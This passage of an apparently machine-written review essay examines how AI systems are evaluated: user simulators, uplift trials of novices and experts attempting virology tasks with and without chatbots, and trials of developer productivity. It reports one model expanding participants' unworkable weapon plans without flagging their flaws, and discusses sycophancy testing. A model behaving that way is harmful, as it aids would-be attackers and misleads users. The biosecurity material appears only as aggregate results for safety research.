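Wang and Hu's closest simulator, which came from a separate test with a different answer format, was off by an average of 22.5 points on how often people relied on the AI. It was off by 8.3 points on how much the subject of the question mattered, while assuming that the subject made no difference would have been off by only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, all far behind the best systems of late 2026.

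### Tests on newer models

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested some of those newer systems on ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. In each conversation, the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Each simulator wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared how often the simulated and real messages disputed what the assistant had said.

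| | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |

(The Claude models wrote replies for only 200 conversations, in which the figures for real users were about a point higher.)

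Real users argued more when the assistant disagreed with them, but GPT-6 Luna, as a simulated user, did not. The two Claude models showed an increase fairly close to the human one, although they argued far more than real users whether or not the assistant disagreed. A simulator can therefore be wrong about how often people do something but roughly right about what makes them do it more.

As a simulated user, GPT-6 Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a second AI model judged false, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. It often argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. That would distort a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's opinions. If the simulated user objects mainly when the model is wrong, the test shows whether the model accepts a fair correction but gives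 little evidence of whether it would hold firm against a mistaken user.

Huang's figures depend on an AI judge, and no people checked its labels using the same definitions. One of two alternative judges found almost no shortfall for Luna. After a challenge, Luna tended to restate its request as if the assistant had misunderstood, and counting all such replies as objections also removes the shortfall. Huang's advice to check each simulator separately is sound whether or not the shortfall is real, since models released within months of each other behaved so differently.

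Training a model specifically to simulate people may help more than waiting for a more capable one. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), models wrote descriptions of users for a simulator to work from. GPT-5.5 scored 0.49 points higher than a small untrained model, but after training, the small model scored 1.05 points higher than GPT-5.5. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a purpose-built simulator with nine billion parameters that scored 94.0 for behaving like real users, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. That is the best match among these studies. However, a simulator that behaves like real users may still lead to different conclusions than they would about which system is safe.

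### When a substitute can be trusted

Doctors have long used substitute measures in place of patient outcomes. In the 1980s they gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a sign of a higher risk of death. The drugs did suppress them, but a trial then found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die. Irregular heartbeats had predicted deaths well among untreated patients, but nobody had checked whether they still predicted deaths once a drug had altered them.

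The same applies to tests of AI. Researchers can trust a benchmark or simulator for a particular decision only where they have compared it with people making that kind of decision. Evidence that a simulator predicts which of two shopping assistants people prefer doesn't show that it can predict how many patients will stay at home with chest pain. Researchers need to repeat the comparison when the system under test, the simulator, or the group of people using the system changes. The gap that Bean and colleagues found might close if better models question patients as a doctor would, but it will grow if models only get better at exams while patients go on sending the same vague messages.

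Automatic checks on the simulator are not enough. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated users gave one agent more favourable feedback than it deserved. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranking, and four separate sets of checks failed to detect it.

A safer approach is to use simulated people to stretch a human sample. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines this idea, which in its simplest form works like this:

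estimate = average of all twins + (average of the people tested − average of their own twins)

Suppose researchers simulate 10,000 real people, and 60% of these "twins" would follow a chatbot's advice. The researchers then test 200 of the real people and find that 45% follow it, whereas their twins had predicted 58%. The twins overestimated by 13 points, so the corrected estimate for the whole group is 47%. With unlimited twins and the best weighting of the twins' and people's answers, testing *n* people gives the same precision as testing n / (1 − ρ²) people without twins, where ρ is the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulate. Testing 200 people is then equivalent to testing about 1,050 if ρ is 0.9, but only 267 if ρ is 0.5. Simulators that rank models correctly but misjudge individuals, as in *PRISM-X*, would therefore do little to reduce the number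 of people researchers need to test.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour for testing agents. Developers would use simulators for broad comparisons of systems, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the systems ranked the same way. Tests without people can also rule systems out. A model that gives dangerous advice when it has the complete case is unlikely to do better with only part of it, unless the test's format caused the failure.

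To settle the dispute, researchers would have to run the same study with people and with simulated users, and repeat both for several generations of models. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) has the right design for one round. Five AI interviewers questioned simulated participants on three topics. The same interviewers then questioned 450 people, 30 for each interviewer on each topic. If researchers published the simulated results first, and these kept leading to the same decisions as the human results as new models and users arrived, the sceptics would be right that most user studies are unnecessary. If the size and direction of the error kept changing, each important release would need its own test with people.

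The part of such a study that involves human subjects can be large and recruit quickly. *SymptomAI* (2026) used the Fitbit app to assign 13,917 people across the United States to five versions of a chatbot that assesses symptoms. Clinicians judged the chatbot's diagnoses, but their judgments don't show what the users did next. Asking the users a week later whether they had seen a doctor would provide much of the missing information.

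## What misuse trials with volunteers can show

Studies of misuse use volunteers as stand-ins for attackers, because researchers can't recruit people who plan to make a biological weapon and watch them use a chatbot. The three views differ again on how much these volunteers can reveal about real attackers.

Most of the evidence comes from biology. For a time, AI companies could point to biology benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. According to the METR post about the eight-week laboratory trial, it remained unclear whether such a model would let a beginner do anything in a laboratory that they couldn't do without it.

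### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices from around Boston, most of them undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could spend four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks modelled the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use.

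The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their usual safety filters. Neither group could use email or messaging or post on forums, so participants couldn't get help from an expert. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The team had registered in advance that its main outcome would be completing all three core tasks. Four AI users and five people who had only the internet completed all three. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, also published the success rates for each task.

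| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Dividing 5.2% by 6.6% gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can change a result like this. If two more AI users had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

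Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps within the four main tasks, and AI users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. To use more of the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. With it, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered. But it draws on hundreds of attempts, while the main result depends on nine successes.

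The outcome surprised most of the 77 people who had predicted it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The 17 virologists, who presumably know most about laboratory work, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with medians of 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

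### What the trial could have missed

Suppose AI really does double a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting this, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 318

The trial had about 76. Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI helped, not whether it made things worse, which lowers the requirement to about 250, still more than three times the number they had. They calculated that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

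Based on pilot tests and expert advice, the researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group are enough to detect a gap that wide. But the tasks were much harder for novices than expected, and when so few people finish, the results give little information about the difference between the groups.

AI may therefore have made a difference even though the trial found "no significant difference", but the trial does limit how large that difference could be. If the median forecast of 12% and 27% had been right, a trial of this size would have found a significant effect about three times in four. The confidence interval extends up to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or about 17%. A doubling is compatible with these results, but a fivefold increase is very hard to reconcile with them.

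That result should have changed the mind of anyone who feared that chatbots had already turned beginners into virologists, but it is much less reassuring to anyone who thinks that even a doubling of the number of people able to make a dangerous virus would be unacceptable. The forecasters seem to have interpreted it this way. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

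### Why novices did so much better at a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with time limits of up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

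This study also has weaknesses. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, typically did one long task each. A few participants found some of the questions posted in full online. These faults are unlikely to account for a fourfold gain, though. Chance is also a poor explanation for the difference between the two studies, because the bottom of this study's interval, 2.63, is just above the top of the laboratory study's pooled interval, 2.62.

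Answering questions is easier than doing experiments, but that is only part of the explanation. Suppose a laboratory task depends on a fact that 20% of internet users and 80% of AI users can find. Then AI should quadruple success in the laboratory too, however hard the manual work is, because four times as many people could attempt it properly. Nothing like this happened, so most internet users were probably not held back by a shortage of answers. They had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and plenty of instructional videos, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. If 90% of people eventually work out a step without AI, then AI can raise success at that step by a factor of 1.11 at most.

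A second explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND went back to the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at how participants chose materials and a method, a part of the DNA task that requires no manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had requested the correct ones. But many had asked for several options, and the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate for the manual part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original figures suggested.

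The 29 may have been abler than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for the average novice. Better chatbots will help only a little if the main obstacle was poor manual skill, but the next models may help a lot if it was wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. They also found that the older models did much worse on badly written questions. Separating the two explanations took a close reading of what participants had typed and written down, because the trial's success rates could not distinguish them.

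A third explanation is how the volunteers used AI. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. In the laboratory, 40% of AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have been the most useful thing to show a model. It isn't clear that more effort would have helped, since people who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group grew more confident that AI would have helped.

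### Smaller trials and trials with experts

Before the Boston trial, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a similar trial with ten of the laboratory's own staff, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone, to attempt a routine procedure lasting three days (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Three of the AI users and one of the others succeeded at the first attempt. After a second attempt, four of the AI users and three of the others had succeeded.

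Even if AI had no effect, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about one time in four. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in this kind of study, so they don't regard the lack of statistical power as a fault to correct next time. They think researchers should record in detail where people fail and how AI helps, rather than run such tests.

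Their observations include details that a developer or a regulator could act on. In an earlier version of the study, a model that could speak and watch video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Participants found the later model's answers accurate enough, but so long that reading them slowed the work down. But a government that has to decide whether a model makes an attack twice as likely needs a numerical estimate, which a study of ten people can't provide.

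Developers also run trials, although they were slow to start. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven major developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, and outside graders scored the plans. The control group had the internet, which Anthropic chose as the most accessible alternative to AI.

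More recent trials have used experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company decided not to release generally, describes a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than the six biologists who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

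With groups this small, it is hard to tell the model's effect from chance or differences in study conditions. The group using Opus 4.5, a still older model, did better than the Opus 4.6 group, averaging 5.6 failures. The conditions may explain this more than the models do, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had only three.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol alone, and in five attempts it averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than with a biologist. As in the novice study, people added little or nothing to what the model could do in writing. For written tasks, the sceptics have a good case that testing the model alone is enough, or even overstates the risk. Their case is much weaker for laboratory work, where a person still has to carry out the steps by hand.

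In another of the company's trials, ten biologists with similar training used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by AI. In some cases, the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out its flaws. A benchmark of well-formed questions will miss this kind of failure, because it occurs only when a user proposes a bad idea.

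Trials with experts have so far tested what they can write with AI, but even a flawless protocol can fail when an expert carries it out. As of mid-2026, nobody appeared to have published a trial of experts using AI in a laboratory. The METR post gives three reasons such trials are harder to run: expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and research that could also help an attacker needs closer oversight.

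This leaves developers relying on a few people's judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic model, agreed with the company that the model probably couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for novel weapons. But it noted that the finding may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that the company had disclosed no independent check. For known weapons, Anthropic already assumes, without waiting for a laboratory trial to prove it, that several of its models could significantly help people with basic technical training.

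### How volunteers differ from attackers

The Boston volunteers earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. They had 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study at home or ask anyone for advice. A determined attacker might spend years on the project, practise using AI, hire help or take a course. In these respects, the trial probably underestimates what an attacker could achieve.

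In other respects, the trial probably overestimates the risk. The volunteers had a fully stocked laboratory and didn't have to hide what they were doing. The researchers had simplified some of the tasks and let participants work on them separately, whereas an attacker would have to connect every stage. An attacker who used a leading company's model would also have to get past its safety filters. According to the METR post, nobody yet knows whether the trial overestimates or underestimates the risk overall.

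These differences affect how often people succeed, but an uplift study measures the gap in success between people with AI and people without it. An extra year of practice might help both groups equally and leave the gap unchanged. Permission to email a professor would probably narrow the gap, because people without AI need an adviser more. Better training in how to question a model would widen it, because only the AI group would benefit. To show that a trial understates the danger of AI, a critic therefore has to explain why a particular difference between volunteers and attackers would widen the gap, not just list the differences.

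One response is to make the volunteers think more like attackers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describes a large planning trial in which each non-expert received a character to play, with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a motive. This may well lead volunteers to choose targets and methods more realistically, but it can't give them an attacker's persistence, because they can quit when they get bored.

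Averages are also a problem, because an attack needs only one person who succeeds, and that person is unlikely to be average. In the Boston trial's internet group, about 14 people completed the DNA task and nine completed the virus task. If the two successes had been unrelated, one or two people would have completed both, but five did. A few participants were evidently much better at this than the rest. For security, whether AI helps such people more or less than others matters more than the average effect, but nine full successes across both groups are far too few to tell.

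### One trial, one route to harm

A trial also covers only one kind of attacker and one kind of attack. The Boston trial tested whether beginners can carry out established procedures in biology. It is sensible to worry about beginners, since they vastly outnumber virologists. But the best-known biological attacks of recent decades involved people with training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to spread anthrax in 1993, had members with scientific degrees, and the FBI concluded that a senior army researcher had sent the American anthrax letters of 2001. Someone who lacks only one or two pieces of knowledge may get more from a chatbot than someone who lacks all of them, and may become dangerous sooner.

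Results for one type of weapon may not carry over to another. Gupta and colleagues studied chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and decided in advance what would count as a material improvement. They confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, so a company that had tested only biological weapons would have missed it.

Their design usefully separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. But no group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a night's sleep and another day's work.

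The two laboratory trials also used chatbots that answered questions. As AI agents come to design experiments and operate equipment themselves, a volunteer's skill will matter less, and studies of chatbot users will be less useful for measuring the danger. Trials of people remain the right method as long as attacks fail because of human mistakes.

### What would settle the dispute

The first step is to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues described such a trial as still to be done and thought it could find more uplift. But the forecasters, after seeing the 2025 results, predicted that only 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. If wrong advice was the main obstacle in 2025, the real figure should be well above their forecast.

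A repeat of the trial needs more people or a better measure. A trial needs about 200 people per group to detect the improvement that AI users showed in growing cells, from 55% to 69%. It needs nearly 4,000 per group to detect the same proportional improvement in completing all the core tasks. Researchers could preregister progress through the steps as a main outcome. This measure would have less construct validity, because people can get further through a procedure without finishing it.

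The next step is to vary what volunteers lack. Researchers could give some participants more time, weeks of practice with AI or a large bonus for success, and recruit some with several years of laboratory experience. If the gap between the AI and internet groups stayed about the same, the objection that volunteers aren't attackers would be much weaker. If the gap grew with skill or motivation, the existing trials would be underestimating the danger, and researchers could estimate by how much. Experts differ so much from one another that researchers should compare each expert's performance on two different tasks of similar difficulty, one done with AI and one without. Half should start with AI, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

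Governments and companies would also have to say beforehand which result would change their decisions. They could start with the forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues, who asked forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Given that result, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So they expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to roughly double the risk outside it, where an attacker also needs materials, secrecy and a reason to attack.

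## How long a finding lasts when models and users change

Repeating the Boston laboratory trial would also show how quickly its results had gone out of date. The three views also differ on how long such findings last, and sceptics expect most of them to be out of date before anyone can act on them. The best evidence comes from software development, where METR began a second version of its own trial two months after the first ended.

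### Two trials of software developers

In the first trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers worked on large software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for a given task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside Cursor, a code editor. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025 and reported how long each one took. The researchers then estimated

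change in task time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

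Screen recordings helped explain the result. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that better models might well speed up the same developers on the same projects.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up that METR started in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI changed task time by an estimated −18% (−38% to +9%) for those ten and −4% (−15% to +9%) for the newcomers. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. But if the two trials were independent, a shift as large as the one from +19% in the first trial to −18%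 would happen by chance only about one time in 40. Better AI is the obvious explanation, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and six of the original developers did not return.

METR published the 19% figure in July 2025. By February 2026, it thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, so the figure was useful as a guide to current tools for about seven months at most.

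### The tasks that never reached the trial

METR (2026) considers the follow-up an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

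Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose developers withhold 40% of their tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on those. On the tasks they submit, it saves 10%. If all the tasks would take equally long by hand, the true average saving is

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

but the trial will show 10%. More participants would not help, because the coin flip only applies to tasks that developers submit. If the withheld tasks were also twice as long as the others, the true saving would be about 39%. (The 40% here is a share of tasks. METR's 30% to 50% is a share of developers, and nobody knows how many tasks they kept back.)

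METR infers that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. That inference depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up most, and in the first trial developers were wrong about whether it sped them up at all. A developer who mistakes less effort for less time might withhold the most tedious tasks rather than the ones AI speeds up most. If AI would save only 10% on the withheld tasks too, withholding them causes no bias. Still, it would be hard for developers not to notice AI cutting a 20-hour job to two hours, so METR's inference is reasonable even though the size of the bias is unknown.

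The newer tools undermined METR's study design as well as its result. Many developers now used AI agents, which can work alone for some time, and did something else while they waited, so it was no longer clear which task an hour belonged to. Some also wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI, so the work differed between the two conditions. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

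### Measuring the effect without an AI-free group

METR has considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have more reason to refuse to join. The trial would also have less statistical power.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave every participant an AI model, randomly assigning either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone does the same task, nobody can withhold tasks that suit AI best.

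However, such a trial measures only how much better the new model is than the old one. Researchers could estimate the total effect by multiplying the results of several trials. If each of three generations made people 1.5 times as fast as the one before, the total would be 1.5³, or about 3.4. But errors multiply too, so if each estimate were 20% too high, the total would be 73% too high. A task hard enough for the first comparison might also be trivial by the third.

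Researchers can also make use of companies adopting AI at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare how work changed at firms that had adopted AI coding tools and at firms that had not yet adopted them, over the same period. The tools raised coding productivity, but not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. With AI agents, people took longer to review the code and asked for more revisions. This design doesn't require anyone to give up AI. But firms choose when to adopt, and those that adopt early may have been about to speed up anyway. Firms without AI will also become scarce, just as developers willing to work without it did.

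When METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it didn't run a trial. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The work was quick and covered unreleased models. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

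### Five threats to a trial of AI

Other researchers have had the same problems. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They published the results in March 2026. The studies covered biology, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields, and had a median of 110 participants.

A model can change during a study, which threatens the result. An interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity trial noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, though its name hadn't changed. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result applies to a mixture of two versions. If it reaches only some participants, differences between versions can look like differences between people. Freezing one version prevents both problems, but researchers then depend on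 the goodwill of the company whose product they are testing.

Control groups that already use AI are harder to deal with. Researchers have to decide what "without AI" means when code editors complete lines automatically and search engines write answers. In METR's first trial, developers could use search engines even when they couldn't use AI. Participants may also cheat. A patient in the control group of a drug trial usually can't obtain the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot. Suppose AI raises success from 20% to 50%, and a third of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate will be 30%, and the measured gain will be 20 points instead of 30. Researchers who know how many people cheated can correct for this:

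effect of using AI = difference between groups / (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Here that gives 20 / (1 − 1/3) = 30 points, provided that cheats gain as much as everyone else.

To find out who cheated, researchers can monitor participants' computers or let people confess without penalty at the end. They can also prevent some cheating by blocking websites or lending out restricted laptops. Rewards for good results make volunteers try as hard as a real employee or attacker would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

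Spillover happens when people in the AI group pass on what they have learned to people in the control group. It is most likely in classrooms, laboratories and offices, and in long studies, which are also the most realistic. Researchers can separate the groups or assign whole classes to one condition. But pupils in the same class tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates, a study that assigns whole classes needs 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as many pupils as one that assigns pupils individually.

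Participants also differ in how well they use AI. An interviewee at an AI company thought a complete beginner would gain little from a model today, but might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can test people's skill beforehand and balance the groups by skill, or train everyone. Training makes the groups more alike, but the result then applies to trained users, who may be rare outside the study.

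Participants nearly always know whether they have AI. Drug trials use placebos so that patients' expectations affect both groups equally, but there is no convincing placebo for a conversation. Someone who expects AI to help may try harder, or may stop checking the work. Researchers can hide the conditions from the people who grade the results, but this solves only part of the problem. Trials that compare two models can also hide which model each person has, as *PRISM-X* did. Paskov and colleagues add that expectations are not always a fault in the study, since real users have them too.

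### Standards for running trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) turns many of these remedies into 33 guidelines. Researchers should register their plan in advance, fix and report the model version, track who actually uses AI, and collect chat logs or interviews that could explain the result. They should also state their findings in a set form and provide more evidence for any wider claim. For METR's first trial, the finding would read roughly as follows: between February and June 2025, among 16 experienced developers working on familiar projects, being allowed to use early-2025 AI tools increased task time by an estimated 19% (2% to 39%) compared with using no generative AI.

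A claim in that form stays true even when it no longer supports the inference that next year's tools will have the same effect. The set form also makes it harder to draw that inference without noticing.

Other guidelines make trials slower because they call for more participants. For new claims about cause and effect, researchers should use a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The confidence interval from METR's first trial implies a p-value of about 0.03, so the slowdown it found would count as suggestive evidence at best. To meet the stricter threshold with the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs about 70% more participants. Testing whether skilled users gain more than unskilled ones takes about four times as many participants as measuring the average effect. The models change while researchers recruit them.

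The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct repeats of earlier trials, which would suit a field that often has to repeat trials. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They also don't solve the basic problem, which by the paper's own account is that AI develops faster than traditional experiments can follow.

### A trial every six months

In his post for METR, Luca Righetti, who helped run the Boston trial, proposes scoring every new model on benchmarks and running a trial about every six months to check the scores. During the Boston trial, frontier models were released at a rate of four in eight weeks. At that rate, about 13 would appear between one trial and the next.

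Suppose a trial tests two models. One scores 60 on a benchmark and raises novices' success in the laboratory by five points, and the other scores 80 and raises it by 15. A company whose new model scores 70 could expect a gain of about ten points without waiting for a trial, and the next trial would show whether that was right. The estimate would be much less certain for a model that scored 95, because no trial has tested people with a model that good. Once every model scores close to 100, the benchmark can't distinguish between them. Models soon reach that point on most biology benchmarks, so his plan would need a steady supply of new benchmarks as well as new trials.

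Even when a company can reverse a release, the plan depends on what could happen between trials. A few months of higher risk may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the danger is too serious to tolerate for that long.

Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well, not the $1.9 million cost, since companies could share it or government institutes could run the trials. Adding another model to a trial costs little but leaves fewer people per model. If the Boston trial had divided its 77 AI users among three models, each would have had about 26, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, he suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear. Researchers would need to keep recruiting for the control group too, or they could mistake a change in the volunteers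 for a change in the models.

### Findings about products and findings about people

A measurement of what people achieve with a particular product can go out of date as soon as the product changes. The 19% slowdown is one example. The bad advice chatbots gave in the Boston trial is another, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

METR's first trial also found that developers badly misjudged their own speed. They thought they had saved 20% of their time, but they had lost 19%. This error may well outlast the tools they used. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic that relied partly on a staff survey about AI. The trial had ended almost a year earlier and its participants' tools were long out of date, but METR still gave the survey little weight, partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it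 is to get accurate answers to such questions. However, METR has not shown that people misjudge newer tools by as much, and the follow-up can't settle the matter because its measure of speed is unreliable.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report another finding that may last. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, participants did better on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension while they had AI help. When they lost it after about ten minutes, they did worse than people who had never had it, and gave up more often. Liu and colleagues think AI had taught them to expect immediate answers. If so, the effect should appear with any model that answers at once, however capable it is, and should be weaker with one that makes people work through the problem first.

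Some things about people change quickly, though. Developers' willingness to work without AI fell within a year, and skill with AI can grow just as fast. To learn whether a finding will last, researchers have to test it with several products, and again after users have had time to change.

Reviews can do part of that work without recruiting anyone. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published in November, checks whether new studies support the findings of a review from March. The number of causal studies in the review grew from 20 to 52 in those eight months, but Stanford SCALE still advises against generalising broadly from them to American schools.

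### Keeping the old model in the new trial

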